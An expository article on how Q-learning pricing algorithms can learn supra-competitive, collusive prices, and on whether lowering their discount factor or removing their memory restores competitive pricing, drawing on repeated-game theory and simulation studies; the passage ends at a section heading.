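# Low discount factors and myopic objectives as a brake on learned price collusion

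## How pricing algorithms learn, and what counts as collusion

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets prices for a seller. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades, and online marketplaces have made them much more widespread. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Many pricing programs follow rules written by a person, such as matching the cheapest rival. Others learn by trying prices, recording the profit and shifting towards the prices that have earned the most. Sellers rarely disclose their software, so nobody outside the firms knows how common the learning kind is. However, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that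 27% of the companies offering repricing tools describe their algorithms as self-learning.

Learning algorithms worry economists because rival sellers who have never communicated can each use one and end up charging more than they would under competition. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that US law has kept prices fair for more than a century by banning secret deals, but these sellers have made no deal. Harrington (2019) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that collusion by software without human involvement does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade.

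That leaves the design of the software as a place to intervene, and the discount factor looks especially promising. The discount factor (δ) is the weight a program puts on profit one period ahead relative to profit now. A program with δ = 0 is myopic, meaning it maximises only current profit, so the threat of a price war next week should not stop it from undercutting a rival today. Does making a program myopic actually bring prices down to the competitive level? And how much does it cost a seller who has legitimate reasons to look ahead, such as a limited stock that will sell for more next month?

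### The repeated pricing game

Most of the evidence comes from simulations of one simple market. Two sellers offer similar products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, customers buy, each seller sees both prices and its own profit, and then both set prices again, with no final period. In the version that Calvano and colleagues made standard, each unit costs 1 to produce and seller 1 sells the quantity

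q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller who cuts its price gains customers partly from the rival and partly from people who would otherwise have stayed out of the market. The products differ a little, so the dearer seller keeps some of its trade.

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round of the game (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). In this market it is about 1.473, well above cost, because the differences between the products give each seller some market power. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above the competitive one is supra-competitive, whatever its cause.

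To compare markets, researchers rescale profit into the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is average profit per seller once learning has settled, πN is profit at the competitive price and πM is profit at the monopoly price. So Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The demand formula gives πN ≈ 0.223 and πM ≈ 0.338. If both sellers charge 1.78, a common resting place in the simulations, each earns about 0.323 and Δ comes to roughly 0.87.

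Some papers build the index from prices instead of profits, including *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). On that scale, the same price of 1.78 scores only 0.68, because profit barely changes as prices approach the monopoly level. The paper's average of 0.67 and the average Δ of 0.85 in Calvano and colleagues therefore correspond to similar prices. A small positive Δ is weak evidence of collusion, because the simulated sellers choose from a grid of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 that does not include the exact competitive price. Two sellers who both pick the nearest grid price above it already show a Δ of about 0.12.

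### Q-learning

The programs in these simulations mostly use Q-learning, a method that stores its experience in a table. The table has a row for every state, meaning every situation that the program can tell apart, and a column for every price. In the standard set-up the state is the pair of prices from the previous period, which makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a Q-value: a running estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing the best-rated price ever after. At the end of a period the program revises a single cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

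new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (profit now + δ · best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α is the share of the old estimate that each new observation replaces. Calvano and colleagues use 0.15 in their main experiment. A high α makes the program overwrite what it has learned too quickly while prices are still fluctuating, and a low α makes it learn slowly.

The last term accounts for the future. To compute it, the program looks up the value it has already recorded for the state its price led to and multiplies that value by the discount factor δ. Q-learning does not forecast what the rival will do.

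The number of rows in a pricing algorithm's table depends on how much past information the algorithm stores. If it records last period's prices, it can set one price for when the rival kept its price high and another for when the rival cut it. Without memory, the table has a single row, so the algorithm cannot respond to a particular price cut and therefore cannot punish a rival for it.

Exploration means charging prices that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them. With probability ε the program picks a price at random; otherwise it picks the best-rated one. In the main experiment, ε starts at 1 and decays so slowly that the program still picks at random about two times in three after 100,000 periods, and about one time in fifty after a million. Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, given enough exploration. But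 here the rival is experimenting too, and no such general guarantee exists for two learners that keep changing each other's environment. Calvano and colleagues instead run each simulation until neither program's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 periods. This typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods, or years if a period lasts a few minutes, so a firm would presumably train its algorithm in simulation first.

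A small market from a laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues illustrates the update rule. Two sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices, and 60 customers buy from the cheaper one at any price up to 4, splitting equally in a tie. If both charge 4, each earns 4 × 30 = 120 per period. A seller who undercuts to 3 serves everyone and earns 180. In this example, the rival uses the strategy that the experiment's algorithm had learned, which is to answer a cut by charging 1 and return to 4 once both sellers have charged 1.

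Suppose that both charged 4 last period, that α is 0.15, and that the table currently rates undercutting exactly level with staying at 4. The program now tries a price of 3. If δ = 0, both prices started with a value of 120, and the update is

0.85 · 120 + 0.15 · 180 = 129

If δ = 0.95, charging 4 for ever is worth 120/(1 − 0.95) = 2,400, so both prices started there. The best course after the cut is to match the rival's 1 for a period, earn 30 and then return to 4, which is worth 30 + 0.95 · 2,400 = 2,310. The update is

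0.85 · 2,400 + 0.15 · (180 + 0.95 · 2,310) ≈ 2,396

The same experience raises the myopic program's estimate and lowers the far-sighted program's. The myopic program will undercut the next time it meets this state, unless it happens to explore. The far-sighted program will stay at 4, although its estimates favor doing so by less than four in 2,400. The example also assumes that the far-sighted program's table already holds an accurate value for the state after the cut. Early in learning it does not, and much of what follows depends on this.

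### The program's discount factor and the owner's

The algorithm multiplies current profit by 1, profit one period ahead by the discount factor δ, profit two periods ahead by δ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − δ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of periods of profit the algorithm takes into account. The effective horizon is 20 periods at δ = 0.95, about 1.5 at δ = 0.35, and 1 for a myopic algorithm, where δ = 0.

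A low δ is an engineering choice, because the patience of the seller who owns the program cannot explain it. An owner who discounts money at 5% a year and reprices daily has a financial discount factor of about 0.9999 per period. With daily repricing, a δ of 0.95 implies a discount rate of about 5% a day. At 5% a year, a δ of 0.35 would suit an owner who changed prices once every 21 or 22 years. The chance that the market will disappear doesn't explain such a low δ either. In the experiment of Normann and colleagues, the game continues with probability 95% after each round, which has the same effect as a δ of 0.95, but to justify 0.35 the market would need a 65% chance of ending every day. A regulator or developer could in principle choose a low δ without any view about how patient the owner is.

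Engineers have a reason to set the discount factor δ below the value that interest rates imply. Calvano and colleagues note that Q-learning works badly when δ is very close to 1, and in their simulations the profit gain eventually falls in that range.

The same paper points out that δ affects both the weight placed on future profits and how strongly the program reacts to new results. Q-values are sums over many periods, so a single period's profit is a small part of them when δ is high. In a settled table, the relative weight of new information is α(1 − δ). With α at 0.15, this is 0.75% at δ = 0.95 and 15% at δ = 0. Lowering δ without changing α therefore reduces the weight on future profits and makes the program react more strongly to its latest result.

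### High prices with and without collusion

Economists define collusion more narrowly than everyday usage, which applies the word to any high prices that sellers bring about together. On Harrington's account, collusion requires a link between one seller's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. In his simplest example, every seller starts with a high price and keeps it as long as all the others have done so, but drops to the competitive price once anyone has undercut. A seller who expects this response may do better by not undercutting. By contrast, sellers might lobby a government for a price floor, which would raise prices above the competitive level without collusion. Calvano and colleagues adopt Harrington's definition, in his words, that collusion involves "a reward-punishment scheme designed to provide the incentives" for prices above the competitive level.

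Definitions of collusion vary. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) applies the word to any outcome in which the players keep their payoffs above the competitive level at a third party's expense. That definition is too broad for a question about short-sightedness, because it covers prices that are sustained in quite different ways.

Prices can also stay high because of learning failure, when the algorithm has not discovered that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such outcomes spurious collusion and observe that they can arise even where real collusion is impossible by design. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen to Q-learners whose value tables start at zero. With positive probability, every seller charges the same high price throughout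 the exploration phase. The recorded value of undercutting is then still zero because no one has tried it, and the high price locks in once exploration stops. The competitive price can lock in the same way, so the outcome depends on which prices the sellers happen to try during exploration.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) identifies at least three phenomena that have been called "algorithmic collusion". In the first, programs with memory learn reward-punishment schemes. In the second, programs without memory drift together to high prices, although they cannot punish. In the third, sellers estimate demand as though they had no rivals, misjudge it and price too high. Only the first is collusion in Harrington's sense.

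According to Calvano and colleagues, in 2008 Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learners that chose quantities instead of prices, found output below the competitive level, and called this collusion. But output fell further when they made the programs myopic and removed their memory, so the threat of punishment can hardly explain the low output.

The two supports for high prices are harder to tell apart than to define. Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had settled on high prices at δ = 0.95, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both run. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When it was small, both prices then fell below the level of the cut, which would be odd if the programs were simply drifting back to their earlier prices but makes sense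 as punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and confirmed that the one-period cut is unprofitable in 92% of them. They then forced a price rise, and in 960 pairs the rival's price dropped much as it did after a cut. They also computed the best complete plan against each rival's frozen strategy, instead of a single cut followed by a return to the old policy. That plan raised profit by 17.5% on average, or 10.4% in five pairs trained to the original stopping rule. They conclude that high prices survive because the programs never try the deviations that would be profitable.

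No learning program could compute such a plan, as they concede, and a live rival would adapt to it. Still, a scheme that deters only the clumsiest form of cheating is a weak form of collusion. The high prices at δ = 0.95 probably depend partly on expected punishment and partly on the programs not having tried the profitable price cut. This matters for the remedy because lowering δ removes the support that expected punishment provides but does not lead the programs to try the cut. The response of prices to δ is therefore evidence about why prices are high as well as a test of the remedy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Calvano and colleagues relied partly on this response when they concluded that the collusion was genuine.

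## Why collusion needs patience

Whether a seller gains by undercutting a collusive price depends on how much weight it puts on the profit it will lose once its rivals respond. In the theory of repeated games, this becomes an exact condition on the discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin recall that research on such games long concentrated on players who do not discount the future, with Friedman as an early exception. The standard argument goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), where a supergame is a game that the same players repeat without end.

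### The critical discount factor

Take the plan in Harrington's simplest example, in which the first price cut sends every seller to the competitive price, and suppose that nobody ever goes back to the high price. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. Let πC be a seller's profit per period while everyone colludes, πD its profit in the one period in which it cheats, and πN, as before, its profit at the competitive price. Colluding for ever is worth πC/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth πD once and πN in every later period, or πD + δπN/(1 − δ). So colluding pays at least as well as cheating if

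πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor for that price. The same condition can be written as

πD − πC ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (πC − πN)

The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the loss in each period of punishment multiplied by the combined weight of all future periods. That weight is 19 at δ = 0.95, 1 at δ = 0.5, about 0.11 at δ = 0.1 and zero for a myopic program.

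In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, the most profitable way to cheat on the monopoly price is to charge about 1.66. A seller that does so earns 0.412 for one period, compared with 0.338 from colluding and 0.223 from competing. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.074/0.189, or about 0.39, which agrees with their figure of about 0.4. Sustaining a lower price of 1.78 requires a discount factor of only about 0.24, because a seller gains less by undercutting it.

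Sellers must also be willing to carry out the threat. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists as a separate condition that retaliating must be in the sellers' own interest once someone has cheated. A grim trigger meets this condition easily, because no seller can do better than to charge the competitive price when everyone else is charging it.

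### Identical goods

The simplest case is a market in which n sellers offer exactly the same product at the same unit cost and customers all buy from the cheapest. Competition then drives the price down to cost, so πN = 0. If the sellers collude and earn a total profit of Π, each receives Π/n. A seller who undercuts the others by a hair takes the whole market and earns practically all of Π. The critical discount factor is therefore

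(Π − Π/n) / Π = 1 − 1/n

The minimum discount factor (δ) needed to sustain collusion is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The target price makes no difference, because a lower collusive price reduces the reward for cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion. At a δ of 0.6, two sellers could sustain the full monopoly price, while three could not sustain any price above cost.

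In such a market, any cap on δ below 0.5 would rule out collusion for any number of sellers, because collusion is easiest with two. The threshold depends on the market, however. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if demand grows by a fraction g each period, the threshold for two sellers falls to 1/[2(1 + g)], because growth makes the future profit at risk larger relative to the profit from cheating today. With growth of 10% a period, the threshold is about 0.45. The prospect of new competitors raises it, because entry would reduce future profits whether or not anyone had cheated.

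### Similar goods

Few sellers offer exactly the same thing as their rivals, and the all-or-nothing result disappears once products differ. Take two sellers with no costs, where seller 1 sells

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂

and seller 2 faces the mirror image. If the rival charges p, the most profitable reply is 0.5 + 0.25p. Both sellers are replying in this way when both charge 2/3, so that is the competitive price, and each earns 4/9. If both charge p, each earns p − p²/2, which is largest at p = 1, the monopoly price, where each earns 0.5. A seller who cheats on a collusive price p earns (0.5 + 0.25p)².

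Putting these profits into the general formula gives a critical discount factor of

(27p − 18) / (3p + 14)

| Collusive price | Profit gain (Δ) | One-off gain from cheating | Loss per period of punishment | Critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.00063 | 0.01056 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01000 | 0.03556 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.03063 | 0.05056 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.06250 | 0.05556 | 0.53 |

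The value for the monopoly price agrees with a general formula in *Standardization and the Stability of Collusion* (Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki, 1997), which puts the minimum discount factor for sustaining that price between 0.5 and 0.6, however similar the two products are. Below that threshold, sellers of identical goods cannot sustain any price increase, but sellers of similar goods can settle for a smaller one.

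The threshold falls to zero as the target price approaches the competitive price. At the competitive price, each seller's price already maximizes its own profit given the other's price, so a small change barely affects that profit. A seller therefore gains almost nothing by cheating when the target is just above the competitive price. But both sellers benefit noticeably from raising their prices together, and they would lose that benefit in a price war. In the example, the gain from cheating grows with the square of the target's distance from the competitive price of 2/3, while the loss grows roughly in proportion to that distance when the target is close to 2/3. At a price of 0.7, one period of punishment costs a seller about 17 times as much as it gains by cheating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove for linear demand in general that the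 threshold rises strictly with the target price.

So in a market of this kind any δ above zero supports some price above the competitive one, and a cap limits the size of the collusion without preventing it. Turning the formula round, the highest price that a grim trigger can sustain is (18 + 14δ)/(27 − 3δ). A cap of 0.1 allows a price of about 0.73, which is 9% above the competitive level. That sounds modest, but it gives the sellers a third of the extra profit of a monopoly, because the first steps above the competitive price are the most valuable to them. Only δ = 0 removes the motive entirely. (If prices can move only in whole cents, a δ very close to zero does too, since even the smallest step up may then be worth undercutting.)

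### Harsher punishments

A cap based on the grim trigger would still be too high, because sellers can threaten something worse than competition. Abreu (1988) introduced optimal penal codes in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*. Such a code prescribes a punishment for every departure from the collusive plan, and a further punishment for any seller that does not go along with the first one. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) had already shown that among similar sellers the best such punishments have a simple stick-and-carrot form, in which everyone suffers badly for a short time and then collusion resumes.

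*Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation* (Lambertini and Sasaki, 1998) works out the punishment for linear demand. In the example above, after one seller undercuts the monopoly price of 1, both charge 1/3, half the competitive price, for one period and then return to 1. Each earns 0.278 in the punishment period. Either could earn 0.340 by charging 0.58 instead, but the punishment would then start again. Undercutting the monopoly price and deviating from the punishment each raise a seller's profit by exactly 0.0625 at first and lower it by 0.222 in the next period. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.0625/0.222, or about 0.28, compared with 0.53 under the grim trigger.

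The same method applied to lower target prices gives thresholds of about 0.20 for a price of 0.9, 0.11 for 0.8 and 0.03 for 0.7. A discount factor capped at 0.1 now allows a price of about 0.79, which earns more than half of the extra profit of a monopoly. With two sellers of identical goods, however, harsher punishments leave the threshold at 0.5, because competition already leaves those sellers with no profit and a seller who expected a loss could leave the market.

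A regulator who set the cap from the grim-trigger formula would be assuming that the sellers do not find a more effective punishment. It is unclear whether a learning program could find one. Calvano and colleagues find that the price wars in their simulations are milder than Abreu's, with prices that stay well above the competitive level.

### How long a period lasts

The discount factor is the weight a seller gives to profit one period ahead relative to profit now, so its meaning depends on the length of the period. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, write it as δ = e^(−rT), where r is the interest rate and T is the time between periods. When sellers can change their prices quickly, T is small and δ is close to 1, so an owner's ordinary impatience does almost nothing to prevent collusion.

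Slower repricing makes collusion harder because a cheat keeps its advantage for longer before anyone can respond. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that if two sellers of identical goods must keep each price for T periods, the threshold discount factor rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T). If δ is 0.9 per day, sellers who can reprice daily are well above the threshold of 0.5. If they can reprice only once a week, the threshold rises to 0.906 and collusion fails. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this reason. Larger, less frequent orders give a supplier more to gain by undercutting and make its rivals wait longer to retaliate.

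A rule that caps a program's δ therefore has to specify the time interval it covers. Suppose a regulator forbids programs to give tomorrow's profit more than half the weight of today's. A program that reprices every five minutes makes 288 pricing decisions a day, so it could comply with a δ of 0.9976 per decision. Every threshold calculated above is far lower than that, so the rule would have no effect on collusion. If the cap of 0.5 applied to each five-minute step instead, the program's effective horizon would be ten minutes. A given δ per step covers less time when a program reprices more often, which makes the program less useful for planning ahead.

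Even δ = 0 can fail to prevent collusion if the accounting period is too long. The two sellers in the linear example might reprice every hour but use programs that count only the current day's profit. If both are charging the monopoly price of 1 and one cheats in the first hour of the day, it earns 0.5625 in that hour and 0.444 in each of the other 23, once its rival has responded, or about 10.8 in total. If it keeps colluding, it earns 24 × 0.5 = 12. Most of the punishment falls within the same day, so a program that maximises only "current" profit still does better by keeping the price high. Myopia removes the threat of punishment only if the period over which the program counts its profit ends before the rival can respond.

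### Removing memory

Taking away a program's memory also makes punishment impossible. If neither program has memory, a price cut has no effect on the rival's later prices, so each seller does best by maximising its profit in each period separately. The only equilibrium is then the competitive price at any discount factor, even δ = 0.99.

Keppo and colleagues derive a formula that covers both remedies. In their model, a seller's rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, and the grim trigger sets in only if the cut has been noticed. The critical discount factor becomes

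(πD − πC) / [πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)]

In the linear example, the threshold for the monopoly price is 0.53 when ρ = 1, 0.69 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.92 when ρ = 0.1. As ρ falls to zero, the threshold rises to 1, which no seller's δ can reach. A program without memory has ρ = 0. The expected cost of cheating is the product of ρ, the weight on the future and the loss per period, so setting either ρ or δ to zero eliminates it.

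Shortening an algorithm's memory alone is unlikely to prevent collusion. Calvano and colleagues note that a one-period memory may restrict collusion very little, because a large set of possible prices can make up for the short record. For instance, the exact prices charged in the last period can indicate how far a price war has progressed.

Sellers can also punish price cuts without remembering past prices, by reacting to the rival's current price. Maskin and Tirole study two sellers who take turns setting prices, so that each moves while the other's price is fixed, and who react only to that price. In one of their examples, the sellers offer identical goods, the monopoly price is 1/2 and total monopoly profit is 9 units per period. A seller who undercuts to 1/3 earns 8 in the first period. Its rival replies with 1/6, and the first seller then earns nothing for two periods before both return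 to 1/2. It therefore earns 8 over the three periods, compared with 13.5 if both had stayed at 1/2 and shared the monopoly profit. This makes the high price stable at discount factors close to 1. Deleting a pricing program's price history could therefore leave the punishment intact if the program still has a live feed of the rival's price.

### Equilibrium and learning

The critical discount factor determines which prices sellers could sustain if they understand the consequences of cheating, but not which of those prices they will charge. In the linear example, every price from 2/3 to 1 is an equilibrium outcome at δ = 0.95, including permanent competition at 2/3. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach.

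Learning algorithms are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues never observe a grim trigger in their simulations. They explain that experimenting programs will sooner or later cut a price by accident, and a grim trigger would then keep both in a price war until further joint experiments ended it. The programs instead learn temporary punishments, which can require more patience. In the linear example, returning to the competitive price for one period would not sustain the monopoly price at any δ, and returning for two periods would sustain it only if δ were at least about 0.67.

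Prices can therefore be above or below the theoretical limit. A myopic program may still charge more than the competitive price, for reasons unrelated to punishment. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a grim trigger could sustain a price of about 1.88 at δ = 0.35, for a profit gain of 0.99, but the programs in their simulations settle far below that.

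## What happens to prices when the discount factor is lowered

In the simulations, lowering the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35 removes most of the price increase. If the learning programs charged the highest price that a grim trigger can sustain, the same change would hardly affect prices in the market of Calvano and colleagues.

### The simulated curve

Calvano and colleagues varied the discount factor δ and kept the rest of their main experiment the same, running 1,000 sessions for each setting. The average profit gain falls smoothly from 0.85 at δ = 0.95 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35.

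If both sellers charge the same price, a profit gain of 0.85 corresponds to a price about 20% above the competitive level, and a gain of 0.16 to a price about 3% above it. The 3% overstates the remaining problem because sellers can only choose prices on a grid. The grid prices on either side of the competitive price are 1.466 and 1.505. If both sellers charge 1.466, or both charge 1.505, neither can gain by switching to another grid price. A fully competitive pair of programs can therefore have a profit gain of either −0.02 or 0.12. The average gain at δ = 0.35 is only 0.04 above the higher of these values. That excess is probably not sampling error, since the standard deviation across sessions is 0.11 in the baseline, which implies a standard error of less than 0.004 for a 1,000-session average.

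The decline begins well before δ falls to the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4, as Calvano and colleagues point out. The programs' punishments seem severe enough to deter price cuts at intermediate values of δ. In a pair that has settled on a price of 1.78 at δ = 0.95, a seller that makes the most profitable cut gains about 0.031 for one period. In the next period both sellers charge roughly 1.54, and the seller that made the cut earns about 0.072 less than if it had kept its price at 1.78. That loss alone makes the cut unprofitable at any δ above about 0.44, and later periods of the price war add to it. A pair that already had these strategies could therefore keep them at a δ of 0.5 or 0.6. It seems more likely that programs trained at those values are less successful at finding such strategies.

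Removing the programs' memory has a similar effect to making them impatient. Without memory, the profit gain is only slightly higher than rounding to the grid would produce. This supports the view that the high prices at δ = 0.95 depend on responses to past prices. The comparison is imperfect because a program without memory has 15 cells to fill instead of 3,375, so it tries each one far more often.

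### The upturn at very low values

When the discount factor falls below 0.35, the profit gain starts to rise again. Calvano and colleagues describe the increase as small and say that the profit gain stays small, but there is no theoretical reason for a less patient program to charge more.

Their explanation is that lowering δ also speeds up learning. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0 raises the relative weight of new information, α(1 − δ), from 0.0075 to 0.15. Half of a cell's value is replaced after about four updates at δ = 0, but only after about 92 at δ = 0.95, where each update puts back most of the old value through the term for future profit. A program that updates fast can respond to its rival's latest experiment as if it were a lasting feature of the market.

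Suppose both sellers are charging 1.544, two steps above the lower competitive grid price. Cutting to 1.505 would raise a seller's profit by only 0.0016. If the rival experiments with the highest price, 1.97, the seller's profit at 1.544 rises from 0.252 to 0.405. With α at 0.15, this raises the seller's estimate for 1.544 by 0.023, about 14 times the gain from the cut. It would take about 16 more ordinary periods at 1.544 for the effect of the rival's experiment to shrink below the gain from undercutting.

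However, the accident raises the estimate by 0.023 whatever δ is, because the update multiplies current profit by α alone and δ affects only the term for future profit. The ratio α(1 − δ) measures new information relative to the whole Q-value, but a program chooses between prices by comparing their Q-values, and the differences can be tiny relative to the total. So it isn't obvious that a higher relative weight leads to worse choices. Calvano and colleagues present their explanation as a belief and do not report a test of it.

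A clean test would hold α(1 − δ) fixed while δ changes. Keeping it at 0.0075 would require lowering α to about 0.0115 at δ = 0.35 and to 0.0075 at δ = 0. But a lower α makes the program slower to discard the arbitrary values that its table starts with. In the main experiment, random exploration visits each cell about 20 times, after which the starting value makes up less than 4% of the estimate. With α at 0.0075, the starting value would still make up 86%. The test would therefore also need more than 400 random visits per cell. If the upturn then disappeared, the speed of learning would be a good explanation for it.

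The same objection applies to the main decline, since the speed of learning changes there too. Calvano and colleagues varied α from 0.025 to 0.25 at the baseline δ, along with the amount of exploration, and the profit gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. This tenfold change in learning speed had a modest effect, so speed is unlikely to account for the whole drop from 0.85 to 0.16. The experiment cannot rule out a contribution, however, because the relative weight of new information was at most 0.0125 in these runs and is 0.0975 at δ = 0.35. Matching that weight at the baseline δ by changing α alone would require an α of 1.95, and the learning rate cannot exceed 1.

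### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

A simpler game makes it easier to see which of the programs' strategies disappear as δ falls. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which amounts to a pricing game where each player either cooperates (sets a high price) or defects (sets a low one). If both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, it earns 50 and the other earns 12. If both cooperate, each earns a reward R. Kasberger and colleagues combined R values of 32, 40 and 48 with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95.

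For each of the 12 combinations, Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of programs with a one-period memory and a learning rate of 0.15. Training stopped when neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. Each pair then played another 1,000 rounds, in which the researchers measured how often the programs cooperated. They compared the results with laboratory data on people playing for money, drawn from earlier experiments and 240 new participants. In the laboratory, δ is the probability that the game continues for another round.

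The grim-trigger threshold in this game is (50 − R)/25, or 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three rewards. Kasberger and colleagues also consider how risky cooperation is for a player who is unsure whether the other player uses a grim trigger or always defects. If the player cooperates and the other defects, the player earns 12 in the first round instead of 25. Cooperation is worth this risk when the probability that the other player uses a grim trigger is above the "belief needed" in the table below, which is calculated from their definition.

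| δ | Reward R | Belief needed | Programs, standard exploration | Programs, long exploration | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | never pays | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.72 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.38 | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.4% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 0.22 | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.09 | 39% | 20% | 80% |
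| 0.90 | 48 | 0.06 | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 60% | 91% | 88% |

Lowering δ reduces cooperation at every reward, with one exception at the top of the range. As in the pricing simulations, the programs stop cooperating at values of δ well above the theoretical minimum for cooperation. With a reward of 40, a grim-trigger strategy can sustain cooperation at any δ above 0.4, but at 0.75 the programs cooperate in fewer than one round in 200.

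The riskiness of cooperation predicts the results much better than the grim-trigger threshold does. Under standard exploration, no combination with a needed belief above 0.25 produces more than 3% cooperation. This makes sense for programs that start by acting at random. When R is 40, defecting against a rival that cooperates half the time earns an average of 37.5 per round, while cooperating earns 26. Programs therefore learn to defect first, and cooperation has to emerge later from experiments by both players. A lower δ reduces the value of successful cooperation, so fewer of these experiments lead to lasting cooperation.

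Even with longer training, the programs don't behave as the theory predicts. In the standard setting, random exploration visits each cell about 20 times. Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, which sharpened the effect of δ. With a reward of 40, cooperation drops from 85% to 20% when δ falls from 0.95 to 0.9, and it is zero at 0.75. Insufficient exploration therefore doesn't explain why the programs defect at low δ. But a δ of 0.9 doesn't prevent cooperation in every market, since the same programs cooperate 81% of the time when the reward is 48.

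People react much less than the programs to δ. With a reward of 40 and a δ of 0.75, people cooperate in 60% of rounds, while the programs almost never cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people can interpret each other's intentions and have learned to cooperate throughout their lives, while the programs start with no experience. Evidence on how patience affects human cartels may therefore underestimate how much a low δ restrains programs like these.

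A clean test of δ would require changing the learning rate, α, which can itself affect cooperation considerably. At a δ of 0.9 and a reward of 40, raising α from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers cooperation from about 40% to about 20%. Longer memory matters less. At δ = 0.5, programs with a memory of two or three rounds still cooperate in at most about 1% of rounds.

The zeros at δ = 0.5 don't show that the same cap would eliminate collusion among sellers who can choose any price, because players in the prisoner's dilemma cannot settle for a small price increase.

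### Learning failure also depends on the discount factor

The one exception to the pattern is at a reward of 48, where cooperation under standard exploration is lower at δ = 0.95 than at δ = 0.9. This is because more programs learn a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two programs using it alternate between cooperating together and defecting together, so they cooperate half the time. At this reward, 56% of programs learn the strategy at δ = 0.9 and 64% at δ = 0.95.

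Threats of punishment do not support this behavior. When both programs are due to cooperate, either could defect and earn 50 instead of 48. This would not reduce its later earnings, because both programs would defect in the next round anyway and the alternation would then continue. The programs have not learned that defecting is more profitable, so this report counts the behavior as learning failure, not collusion.

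Even so, the strategy becomes rarer as δ falls. At a reward of 48, the share of programs using it is 38% at δ = 0.75 and 5% at δ = 0.5. The update rule explains why. After both players have defected, the program compares two estimates: 48 plus δ times its recorded value for the state after joint cooperation, and 50 plus δ times its recorded value for the state after it alone defected. The second should be larger by 2. The program will get the order wrong if it underestimates the value of the second state by more than 2/δ. That is an error of 4 in a value of about 65 (6%) at δ = 0.5, and 2.1 in a value of about 724 (0.3%) at δ = 0.95. A smaller percentage error is therefore enough to reverse the order when δ is high, while at δ = 0 errors in these values have no effect on the comparison.

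If prices fall when the discount factor δ is lowered, that doesn't prove the original prices were collusive, because some forms of learning failure also disappear at lower δ. This still helps someone who only wants lower prices, since a lower δ can remove some high prices that no punishment supports.

### Sellers who take turns

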